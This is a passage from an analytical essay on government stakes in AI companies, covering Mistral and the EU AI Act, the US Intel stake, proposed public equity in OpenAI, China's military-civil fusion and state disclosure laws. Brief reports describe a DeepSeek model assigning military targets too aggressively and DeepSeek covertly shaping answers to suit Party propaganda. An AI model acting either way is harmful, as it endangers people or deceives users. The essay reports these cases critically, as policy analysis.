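Restrictions on people entering government have a different drawback. The American centre has agreements with five companies, so a recruit who had recently worked at two of them could test the models of only the other three. The centre would lose that person's help with the companies they had the most recent knowledge of. As a compromise, such recruits could explain how a former employer works while somebody else runs the tests and signs the findings. For a financial stake, selling the shares is a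 cleaner remedy, and it seems to deserve attention because Birhane and colleagues counted four officials who still owned part of a company. However, a requirement to sell may deter recruits whose shares are in a private company and hard to sell.

None of these rules changes a shared outlook, because people keep it through any waiting period. To counter it, an agency needs staff and advisers from more varied backgrounds. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, and funding AI research independently of the industry. This would also ease the shortage of specialists, and an agency with more places to recruit from can more easily set stricter rules for the people it hires from AI companies. But training specialists takes years, and until then the companies will employ many of the people who could check their work.

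## National champions in Europe and the United States

Governments can have a stake in the AI companies they regulate. The stake is financial when the state owns shares, and political when the company is a national champion, one that a government favours because it sees the company's success as the country's own. An official can sell any shares in AI companies before joining an agency that tests AI models, but a government usually keeps its stake while it regulates.

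A government with a financial or political stake in an AI developer has more to lose from regulating it strictly. Suppose that stopping a release would protect the public but cut the developer's value by a tenth. A government that owns shares would lose money, and ministers who have praised the company as proof of national strength would be embarrassed. They may still stop the release, but the danger has to look worse before they do. The stake can also affect how strict the government makes the law in the first place.

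Owning shares in a company also gives a government some reason to be careful, since a disaster blamed on the company would destroy their value. That reason is weaker when nobody can trace a harm to the company, as may often happen with AI.

### Mistral and the EU's AI Act

Three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Within weeks they raised €105 million from investors including Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank. France therefore had a small financial stake in Mistral in addition to its strong political interest in the company.

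Cédric O, France's digital minister until May 2022, became an adviser to Mistral and bought shares in it for about €176. The French press valued them at roughly €23 million by the end of 2023. France's public-ethics authority had restricted O's lobbying of former government colleagues for three years, and O denied any conflict of interest. In September 2023 the government appointed both O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, to a committee advising it on generative AI.

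The EU was then negotiating its AI Act, and the European Parliament wanted binding duties for every developer of a general-purpose model. In June 2023 O helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives warned that the Parliament's draft would damage European competitiveness. Mensch argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI rather than the models themselves.

In November, talks between the Parliament and the member states stalled, and France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that took a similar position, proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December.

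| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Required for all general-purpose models | A published description of each model, under a code | Required, with lighter duties for many open models |
| Assessing and reducing risks | Required for all general-purpose models | Left to codes of conduct | Required only for models with "systemic risk" |
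| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Mistral's 2023 models were almost certainly below that threshold. But two days after negotiators reached a deal on the Act, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France held out until February 2024, when all the member states approved the text.

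### What the lobbying changed

The three governments did not get their main demand, because the duties in the final Act are binding and carry fines. They may have won smaller concessions, as most developers escaped the risk assessments that the Parliament had wanted from all of them, and open models, which Mistral was then publishing, got lighter treatment. However, Spain, which was chairing the member states' side of the talks, had already suggested in October that only the most capable models should have the heavier duties, so the joint paper does not fully explain why the Act divides models this way.

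It is less certain that Mistral changed France's position. When France held the presidency of the Council of the EU in early 2022, it circulated a draft that included duties for general-purpose AI. It became more hostile to such duties once it had Mistral to protect, but by then ChatGPT had also made these models look far more valuable. Germany and Italy took the same position as France. Germany had a smaller champion, Aleph Alpha, but Italy had no comparable company.

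O had a financial motive and excellent contacts, which justify the ethics authority's concern. But they don't show that ministers, who already wanted a French AI industry, would have decided differently without him.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying in Brussels, made the broader allegation in *Trojan Horses* (2024) that European start-ups had helped large American companies weaken the Act. Weeks after the member states approved the text, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. The announcement angered some members of the Parliament who had heard Mistral described as Europe's independent alternative. But a small developer had its own reasons to want lighter rules, whether or not Microsoft shared them.

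Whatever its reasons, the French government acted as the fusion objection's second premise predicts and tried to spare Mistral, a company it wanted to succeed. But it could not do so alone, and the Parliament and the other member states, which had less to gain from Mistral, kept the binding duties. Similarly, Chinese, Canadian and European regulators, which had less stake in Boeing's success than the FAA did, grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA.

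### Mistral as a supplier, and the delays to the Act

The French state's ties to Mistral have grown since then. In February 2025 Macron urged television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. That September Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. Most of the money came from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, and Bpifrance invested again. In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement that lets the military and related public bodies use Mistral's models on French infrastructure.

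These deals give France practical reasons to protect Mistral, apart from prestige. If the European Commission, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, restricted a Mistral model, French soldiers might lose a tool they were using. The ministry chose Mistral partly so that no foreign government could cut off its supply, and it would be unlikely to welcome an interruption by the Commission.

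In July 2025 Mensch joined the heads of Airbus, ASML and other European companies in asking for a two-year pause in the Act. The Commission refused, and the duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August as planned. By then Mistral had agreed to sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply. This suggests that Mistral could accept the rules Mensch had asked to postpone.

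The Commission became more accommodating in November 2025, when it proposed to delay the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. The rules had been due to apply in August 2026, and the proposal would move them to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Mistral was one of many companies, both European and American, that had lobbied for a delay, and the technical standards needed for compliance were also late. The proposal left in force the duties on general-purpose models, which Mistral had fought in 2023.

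### The American government's share of Intel

The United States has gone further than France in buying shares. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take a 9.9 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel. President Trump had recently called for its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign, and Tan then went to the White House to repair relations. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* distinguishes such investments from the bailouts of 2008 because their purpose is to strengthen industries the government considers strategic.

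Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing to its investors, sets out the terms of the US government's investment in the company. The government would pay Intel $8.9 billion, all of which it was already due to receive under earlier agreements, mostly as grants. In return, the government would get up to 433 million shares at an average of about $20.47 each. It would also get the right to buy 241 million more at $20 each if Intel gave up majority ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies.

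Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had promised that the government would hold non-voting shares in Intel and would not meddle, according to Fortune (2025). The shares do carry votes, but the government must normally cast them as Intel's board recommends. It may vote as it likes on proposals that would seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government or break the agreement. These terms give the public very little control over Intel and protect its managers from other shareholders.

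The agreement, which made the government an investor in Intel, also released the company from most of its obligations under the original grant, as far as the law allowed. This is some evidence that a government asks less of a company once it owns part of it, though the obligations were conditions of an industrial subsidy and had nothing to do with safety.

The government's investment in Intel has paid well so far. Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026) put the paper gain at almost $27 billion in April. *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns* (Rami and Griffin, 2026) reported that the shares peaked in June, after Trump said Apple would work with Intel, and had fallen 37 per cent by late August. An analyst quoted in the article said investors now saw the government as "a customer and a spokesperson" for the companies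 it part-owned.

Intel shareholder Richard Paisner sued in March 2026 to undo the deal, which his complaint called an "extortionary" seizure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). The case depends partly on whether the CHIPS Act, which funded the grants, let officials demand shares in exchange. By August, Lutnick and Intel's directors had asked the court to dismiss the case. If Paisner is right, the government coerced Intel into the deal, even if the two sides have since found common interests.

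The Commerce Department, which holds these shares, also runs American export controls and houses the government's AI testing centre. It has already tied export licences to revenue. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for licences. This gives the regulator a financial reason to approve exports. On $1 billion of sales, the government would receive $150 million if it judged the exports safe enough to allow and nothing if it refused.

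### From chipmakers to AI developers

OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a public stake in AI companies to the Trump administration in 2025. The idea became public in June 2026, when Trump spoke of making Americans partners in the industry. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a national investment fund. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea, and TechSpot reported that Anthropic was not involved in the talks.

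In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of the company. Altman wanted every leading American developer to give the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth.

Senator Bernie Sanders had by then introduced a bill for a 50 per cent public stake in AI companies, the plan that had led David Sacks to warn of state–industry fusion. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a one-time tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A seven-member commission would hold the shares and could not sell them.

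| | Intel | OpenAI's proposal | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public share | 9.9 per cent | 5 per cent of each leading developer | 50 per cent of the largest AI companies |
| How the government gets it | Grants converted into shares | Companies give it | One-time tax |
| Votes | Normally follow the board | Not specified in the reports | A commission uses them to block harmful decisions |
| Estimated value | $36 billion in April 2026 | $42.6 billion for OpenAI alone | $7 trillion |

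Neither plan for AI developers is close to happening. OpenAI's talks were at an early stage, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Sanders's bill had little chance in a Republican Congress and will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, though he could reintroduce it. Trump is still interested in the government owning shares. AIAIAI.FYI's *Trump raised idea of US government taking equity stake in Nvidia* (2026) relays a Semafor report of 1 December that Trump had suggested a stake in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, with no deal announced.

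News of OpenAI's proposal came six days after the company limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, while it was still waiting for clearance. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* quotes an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic who said the proposal looked like a "political move" to win favour. Altman had raised the idea more than a year earlier, so the delay cannot have inspired it. But a company creates a conflict of interest, whatever its motives, when it offers shares to the officials who decide when it may sell its product.

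### A 5 per cent stake beside a fine

OpenAI's funding round in March 2026 valued it at $852 billion, so 5 per cent would be worth

0.05 × $852 billion = $42.6 billion.

Fines under existing AI laws are far smaller than the stake. California can fine a frontier developer up to $1 million for a violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer 3 per cent of its annual revenue. If OpenAI's revenue were $30 billion, that would be $900 million, or about 2 per cent of the stake.

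A government that owned 5 per cent of OpenAI would have a much stronger conflict of interest over model releases than over fines. A $1 million fine, California's maximum for a violation, would cost the government at most $50,000 as a shareholder. If officials blocked an important model and OpenAI's value fell by a tenth, the government's shares would lose $4.26 billion.

Even $4.26 billion is a small sum for the US federal government, which spends about $7 trillion a year, or $4.26 billion in a little over five hours. The government also taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent, which already gives it a larger claim on OpenAI's future profits than 5 per cent of the shares would. It therefore already has a financial interest in AI companies, which critics overlook when they say that shares would suddenly create one.

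Shares still differ from a tax in two ways that matter to a regulator. First, the price of a listed company's shares changes daily, and a fall after a strict decision is easy to blame on the official who made it. Second, a tax applies to every profitable company, so the government has little reason to prefer one over another. A government that owned shares only in OpenAI would profit when OpenAI beat Anthropic, and it could help OpenAI by clearing its models sooner. Altman's plan for equal contributions would reduce that temptation if the other developers agreed to take part.

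The conflict would be far larger under Sanders's bill. If a $7 trillion fund fell by a tenth, it would lose $700 billion, about as much as the government spends in five weeks. The bill would let the government pay out 5 per cent of the fund's value each year, or roughly $1,000 per person. Under the same rule, OpenAI's 5 per cent alone would yield about $6 per person. A strict decision that reduced these payouts by a tenth would cost each person about $100 a year under the bill, enough for voters to notice, compared with a barely noticeable 60 cents from the OpenAI stake.

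### Leniency, rescue and the public's votes

According to Quartz, Senator Elizabeth Warren thinks a government that owned part of OpenAI or Anthropic would have a powerful reason to be lenient on safety and to rescue the company if it failed. The worry about rescue has some basis. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in November 2025 that the government should "backstop" the company's spending on chips and data centres, but later withdrew the remark (SiliconANGLE 2026). Lichtenberg cites internal projections that OpenAI will lose $14 billion in 2026.

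Governments also rescue companies they do not own. The US government held no stake in General Motors before the financial crisis. It put in nearly $50 billion, received about 60 per cent of the company and lost roughly $10 billion when it sold its shares. It acted because a collapse would have eliminated many jobs, and it would have similar reasons to save an AI developer that the army and thousands of businesses relied on. A $42.6 billion holding would add little to those reasons, while a $7 trillion fund that paid every household would add a major one. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but a later Congress could pay for a bailout with other money.

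Sanders thinks ownership would have the opposite effect from the one critics claim. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, explains that the commission would use its voting shares "to block decisions that hurt the American people". Sanders told NPR in *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that Altman was unenthusiastic about the bill. A company that is happy to discuss giving up 5 per cent but dislikes giving up 50 probably thinks the larger share would bring real control.

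Half the votes would make the commission a stronger check than the present testing centre. Directors on the board could tell it about a model before release, and it could refuse to support managers who ignored its concerns. But shareholders do not normally vote on individual products, so the commission would have to work through those directors, who would need their own technical staff to judge a model.

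A bigger difficulty is that the commission would be responsible both for preventing harm and for a fund expected to pay every American. It could not sell shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, and Sanders has acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable. A commission under pressure to produce those payments would want the companies to increase their profits quickly. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar dual mandate, which led it to put new reactors ahead of safety questions.

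The president would nominate the commission's members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. That would make it harder to fill the commission with loyalists. But in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, Schena (2026), who has studied national investment funds for nearly 20 years, doubts that Washington currently has the discipline and strong governance that such a fund needs.

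### Separating the owner from the regulator

One answer to Warren is to have one public body hold the shares and another make safety decisions. There is some evidence from other industries on whether this works.

The economists Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman studied telephone companies in 15 EU countries in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (2006). New competitors had to pay the old national company a regulated price to connect calls to its customers. Edwards and Waverman found that this price was higher where the state owned more of the old company, which benefited that company. The effect was weaker where the regulator was more independent of the government. This supports both the critics' diagnosis and the proposed remedy, though a connection price is much easier to judge than the safety of an AI model.

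Evidence from American environmental law is less encouraging. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, compared public and private power plants and water utilities. The public ones broke clean-air and drinking-water laws more often and were less likely to be penalized. Many belonged to cities, while state or federal agencies enforced the law, so owner and regulator were already separate. This may be partly because fines on a city utility fall on local residents and city officials can appeal to other politicians for help. An AI company in which the state held 5 per cent would still answer mainly to private investors, so it would probably behave more like the private plants.

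A well-protected regulator can be strict even with a company the state almost wholly owns. In 2019 France's nuclear safety authority ordered the electricity company EDF, then about 84 per cent state-owned, to repair eight faulty welds in its new Flamanville reactor before starting it. EDF had wanted to put off the repairs until 2024. They delayed the reactor by years and added €1.5 billion to its cost. The authority's five commissioners served six-year terms that the government could not renew, so they had little to gain by pleasing it.

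Government ownership does not explain every regulatory failure, as the case of General Motors shows. The American road-safety agency considered investigating faults linked to the company's ignition switches in 2007, before the government owned any shares, and again in 2010, when the government owned most of them. Both times the agency decided against a formal investigation. The company began recalling the cars in February 2014, two months after the Treasury had sold its last shares. Poor technical understanding seems to have contributed more than ownership to the agency's failure to identify the defect.

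For AI, separation would mean at least moving the shares out of the Commerce Department, or moving export controls and model testing away from it. The regulator's head would also need a fixed term and protection from dismissal, because otherwise a president who wanted a higher share price could pressure both bodies. With those protections, separation would answer much of Warren's concern about leniency, but it would do little about rescues, which Congress and the Treasury decide. It also wouldn't stop a government from weakening the law itself. France had an independent nuclear regulator that could overrule EDF in 2019, but in 2023 French ministers argued in Brussels for softer rules on Mistral.

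## China's military–civil fusion

In China the Communist Party controls the government, the army and the legislature, so its leaders can help or punish an AI company without persuading anyone outside the Party. French ministers who wanted softer rules for Mistral, by contrast, had to bargain with other governments and an elected parliament. China's leaders also have a national strategy, military–civil fusion, for joining civilian and military technology, industry and staff. In American debates, some opponents of AI regulation treat China as a warning of where regulation leads. Others see China's support for its companies as a reason for the United States to support its own.

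"Fusion" means something narrower in the Chinese strategy than in the objection to regulation. Chinese leaders want civilian companies and universities to supply the armed forces, and defence firms to share technology with the civilian economy. The strategy could succeed without making the companies powerful, and they could also gain power alongside the state without selling anything to the army.

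### Origins and organisation

Chinese leaders have tried to connect the country's military and civilian economies since the end of the Mao era. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces the effort to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the term military–civil fusion in 2007. Deng mainly wanted arms makers to help the civilian economy, whereas Xi Jinping wants the military and civilian economies to strengthen each other.

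Xi made fusion a national strategy, and according to People's Daily's *Xi stresses integrated military, civilian development* (2017), he heads the central commission that oversees it. The Party's Central Committee, the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, all back the science plan translated in CSET's *The 13th Five-Year Special Plan for S&T Military-Civil Fusion Development*. Local governments write their own versions. CSET's *Tianjin Municipal Action Plan for Military-Civil Fusion Special Projects in Intelligent Technology* summarises one for 2018–2020, which promised a joint military and civilian research platform serving six defence industries.

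Much of the national policy aims to remove obstacles to cooperation between the military and civilian organisations. In December 2017 the State Council of China (2017) called for fewer permits for weapons production, and for military and civilian bodies to share laboratories, test facilities and standards. Xinhua's *China to allow more private capital in military industry* (2017) gives the policy's principle as "being led by the state and operated by the market". Leaders would have had little reason to keep demanding these changes if civilian firms had already supplied the army freely. Officials have used the term "military–civil fusion" less often in public in recent years, but McFaul and colleagues think the officials' goals have stayed the same.

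### How the state draws companies in

The government relies heavily on money to promote fusion. The army buys from companies, and since 2015 it has opened more of its purchasing to public bidding. Governments also set up guidance funds, which often combine state and commercial money to invest in industries the state favours. In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai count more than 35 such funds set up for military–civil fusion since 2015, expected to total $68.5 billion. They warn that some funds may have claimed more money than they raised, or may have passed it back to state-owned arms makers.

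Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, reportedly worked on AI for military command in a laboratory it shared with China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence company.

Party committees and small state shareholdings give the Party a presence inside companies, whether or not those companies do military work. MacroPolo (2020) found Party organisations in 92.4 per cent of China's 500 largest private firms. They are less common in small firms, which often employ fewer than the three Party members needed to form one. According to Asia Times, many of these committees do little more than hold study sessions and social gatherings, though Xi has asked more of them. Stanford University's *Legal Expert Curtis Milhaupt Shows Surprising Variation in Adoption of Party-Building Policies* describes a study of company charters from 2015 to 2018. The study found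 less Party control over state-owned companies than people usually expect, and more over private ones.

A state body may also buy what investors call a golden share, a stake of about 1 per cent in a company or its subsidiary that carries special rights. A fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, bought such a stake, of 1 per cent, in a ByteDance subsidiary. Asia Fund Managers' *China takes golden shares in Alibaba, Tencent next* reports that the fund could then name one of the subsidiary's three directors, who has a say in strategy, acquisitions and content. The regulator's investment fund has invested in more than 40 technology firms, including the AI company SenseTime, but Oman Observer's *China’s golden tech grab* notes that most of these investments do not appear to carry such rights.

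The American government has much less control over Intel, of which it owns 9.9 per cent, so the size of a state's stake in a company is a poor guide to how much the state directs it.

### What American officials misread

In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said that Chinese companies must share technology with the military under penalty of law. Kania and Laskai found no law that required companies to take part in military–civil fusion. The investor Peter Thiel had made a similar claim about China's constitution, apparently referring to a 2017 change to the Communist Party's constitution. The Party constitution binds only Party members, and it mentions fusion in a list of strategies that also includes rural revitalization. China's legislature had put a fusion law on its agenda by 2012, but the draft had made little progress by 2020.

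Chinese companies still have reason to fear refusing to cooperate. The National Security Law of 2015 requires every citizen and enterprise to "safeguard national security", a duty that officials could interpret to cover almost anything. Officials can also pressure a company without citing any law. But Kania and Laskai doubt that coercion can build a defence industry. Officials might force one firm to hand over an invention, but a modern weapon needs thousands of suppliers that work well together.

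In practice, few private companies took part. Chinese experts estimated that 2 per cent of private high-tech firms did defence work in 2019, up from less than 1 per cent in 2010. Civilian customers often paid better, and military licences took time to obtain. Companies with foreign investors could not get them at all, which was an obstacle for many of China's leading technology firms. The strategy was partly an attempt to repair a defence sector long dominated by protected state-owned companies.

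In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) put more weight on the strategy's importance than before, telling a congressional commission that it was "a consequential component" of Beijing's plan to overtake the United States. Both judgements can be right, since a policy can matter a great deal to a government that has so far carried it out badly.

### Who wins the army's AI contracts

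McFaul and colleagues provide better evidence of what has changed. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military published between January 2023 and December 2024, and used language models to extract the winners, bidders and prices. They counted 1,560 organisations that had won contracts and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two.

Of the 338 organisations, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions did, but their contracts averaged about $170,000, compared with about $747,000 for state-owned companies. Where the notices gave a price, state-owned companies received $242.9 million of the $387.1 million that went to the 338 organisations, or about 63 per cent. Eleven of the 15 most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions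 with defence ties, and CETC alone won 90 contracts.

iFlytek Digital won the most contracts of any private company. Its 20 contracts included one for speech processing and translation. Sichuan Tengden comes closest to what the strategy's planners intended. A former engineer at a state-owned aircraft maker founded it in 2016, two provincial-level governments invested, and it sold a combat drone to the army's missile force. Chinese private companies had very rarely supplied a complete weapon system before.

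Private bidders won 61 per cent of the contracts for which the notices listed them, and state-owned companies won 63 per cent. These similar rates suggest real competition, but the notices list only the three most competitive bidders for each contract and so omit many losers. They also exclude classified purchases, and some apparently private firms probably have hidden state ties. McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether the fusion strategy had brought in the new suppliers or China's technology industry had simply grown.

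The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled only $535.5 million over two years. By comparison, the Pentagon's four AI agreements of summer 2025 were worth up to $800 million combined. China's secret contracts may be much larger, but the public figures do not show that its military has absorbed the country's AI industry.

### DeepSeek and other frontier models in the army

Chinese military buyers have begun requesting frontier models by name. In autumn 2025, the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* identified dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies had won most of the contracts. Some military researchers had doubts about the technology, and one group warned that a smaller DeepSeek model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

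In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese AI models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the military records cited in the investigation. One called for DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" at a training site for cyber operations. Another named four families of models, including Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi, that had to run on a military network with no internet connection. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the army had used DeepSeek.

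These notices show what the army wants, but not whether the developers agreed to help. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish many of their models for download, so an army can run them without asking the developers, just as an American company can. Airbnb told the House investigators that it used customised Qwen models for customer support and had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer.

The committees' findings about Zhipu, another leading developer, are more troubling. People associated with a military cyber-intelligence unit had visited its Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees took the visits as a sign of a link between Zhipu and the unit, a judgement they held with "moderate confidence", but they did not say what the visitors discussed.

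The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published before the Zhipu findings, found no evidence that Chinese AI labs were deeply involved with the military. It contrasted them with Anthropic, whose engineers had worked inside the National Security Agency. On the public record, American frontier developers still have closer ties to their country's military than Chinese developers have to theirs. This comparison is uncertain because of Chinese secrecy, and it applies less well to older AI companies such as Baidu and iFlytek.

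### A strict regulator that answers to the Party

The Chinese state also regulates these companies, often severely. In 2022 it began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. In 2023 it added security assessments and registration for generative AI services offered to the public. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, explains how registration became a licence. Even when a developer had completed the paperwork, regulators began withholding approval until they were satisfied that its model was safe and reflected "core socialist values".

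These rules govern what the public may use and read. They do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they do not protect citizens from military or police uses. They also involve developers in censorship. According to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, congressional investigators found that DeepSeek covertly changed its answers to suit Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires.

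The crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020 showed how far the state would go against its most successful firms. That November, regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised them the month before. In 2021 they fined Alibaba, the online retailer Ma also founded, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market position.

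Regulators later shifted from fines and sanctions to small ownership stakes that came with board seats, according to a student brief from GW Law. The NZ Herald reports that in January 2023 the internet regulator's fund took 1 per cent of an Alibaba subsidiary to tighten control over content on its video service and web browser.

China does not fit the fusion objection's last premise, that a state and a company with common interests will not oppose each other. Chinese leaders wanted Alibaba and Ant to succeed and still punished them. The Cyberspace Administration does check companies, but on the Party's behalf, and no independent body can check the Party.

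Cooperation between the state and companies does not make the public safer from either. McFaul and colleagues recount that iFlytek, the company from which iFlytek Digital split off, helped to develop an automated system for recognising and monitoring voices, and played a key part in government surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet. Strict regulation of AI companies did not protect the people under surveillance, because the regulator and the customer were parts of the same state. Opposition between the state and companies protects the public only if someone independent of both can also oppose them.

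### China as a warning

In May 2026, Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, used China to argue against American regulation. The White House was then considering reviewing new models before their release. Loesel warned that such powers tend to expand. Officials might first ask a company to show that its model would not help with cyberattacks, and later ask why it disagreed with federal policy. Loesel preferred voluntary tests at the Commerce Department's centre.

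Officials were influencing releases within weeks of the June order for a voluntary review, which partly supported the warning. But the voluntary tests Loesel favoured were already under way and did not prevent that influence.

China's example shows how much harm officials can do with the power to approve AI models when nobody can challenge them, but it doesn't show that regulating AI would give an American government power like the Chinese Communist Party's. The Party controlled newspapers, broadcasters and websites for decades before it began registering algorithms, so its power did not come from regulating AI.

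How closely American policy resembles China's depends on what companies and outsiders can do about a decision they dislike.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Little prospect of redress against the Party or army | Anthropic won one case against the government and lost another |
| Press | The state censors reporting | Reporters revealed much of the secret review framework |
| Refusal | Usually delay or partial compliance, in private | Anthropic refused the Pentagon publicly and suffered for it |
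| Exit | Regulators punished the ride-hailing company Didi after it sold shares in New York | A company may decline military work, though officials may retaliate |
| Party control | Party units in most large firms, and Party members on some boards | No equivalent, though presidents put pressure on executives |
| Duty to assist the state | Broad duties on every citizen and company | Particular powers, such as the Defense Production Act, which companies can contest in court |

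Chinese companies can resist to some extent. Kania and Laskai describe how, when regulators asked Didi for its users' data, the company handed over paper printouts that were hard to use. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring scheme. But these cases date from before most of the crackdown. In 2021 regulators had Didi's app removed from Chinese app stores days after its New York share sale, and a year later they fined the company about $1.2 billion. The companies in these cases were also protecting their business, and none publicly refused the army on principle, as Anthropic did.

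China and the United States are most alike in how much freedom their officials have to delay a model. China is more open in one respect, because it publishes its registration rules, while the American framework of August 2026 is still secret. Kania and Laskai wrote in 2021 that the rule of law let American companies work with the government "without fear of government intrusion", a claim that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic has made harder to defend.

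The comparison with China fails mainly because Americans outside the government and the companies have more ways to act than their Chinese counterparts. Even when the state and a company cooperate and neither goes to court, reporters can expose the arrangement, Congress can investigate it, employees can object and voters can remove the officials responsible. An American government that wanted China's degree of control would have to weaken all of these checks, and an AI licensing law would not do that by itself.

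### China as a model

The House committees' investigation found that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing helped Chinese developers bear heavy losses while selling models at prices American companies struggled to match. The committees' first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". Others go further and propose a joint national project between government and AI developers.

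Chinese support for AI developers is a fair reason to consider American support, but it does not show that the United States needs to copy Party control. Chinese planners took much of their strategy from the United States. Kania and Laskai report that these planners regarded it as the country with the highest level of fusion and modelled research competitions on those of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Jamestown Foundation's *Civil-Military Fusion and the PLA’s Pursuit of Dominance in Emerging Technologies* reports that after SpaceX launched its Falcon Heavy rocket in 2018, experts at a Chinese aerospace academy complained that their own space industry made too little use of outside resources.

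The contract data also support the less controlling parts of the strategy. New suppliers appeared as the army opened its purchasing to more bidders, which a government can do without putting officials on company boards. The Cairo Review argues that tighter control could drive away Chinese labs' best researchers and slow their work, and that Beijing knows this. The Review expects China to keep steering its AI companies through purchasing, standards and access to computers, and to reserve formal nationalisation for a crisis.

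Copying China's military–civil fusion could also make the rivalry worse. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a private company's values override national security. American analysts often assume that Chinese labs already effectively belong to the state. If each government responds by drawing its own companies closer to the state, it gives the other more reason to do the same.

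## Disclosure laws in California and New York, and the EU's powers over AI models

California and New York require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and can fine those that don't. Officials can enforce these duties without a company's permission. The European Union goes further by giving its officials a legal right to inspect models. If such laws work, they are the best answer to the fusion objection, because they would let a government oversee AI companies without becoming their partner.

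### What the state laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026. The table is based on the Californian text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and on a summary of the final New York law by the law firm Davis Polk.

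| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
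| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who manage the risk of serious incidents | No protection |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General, with the department enforcing filings and fees |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

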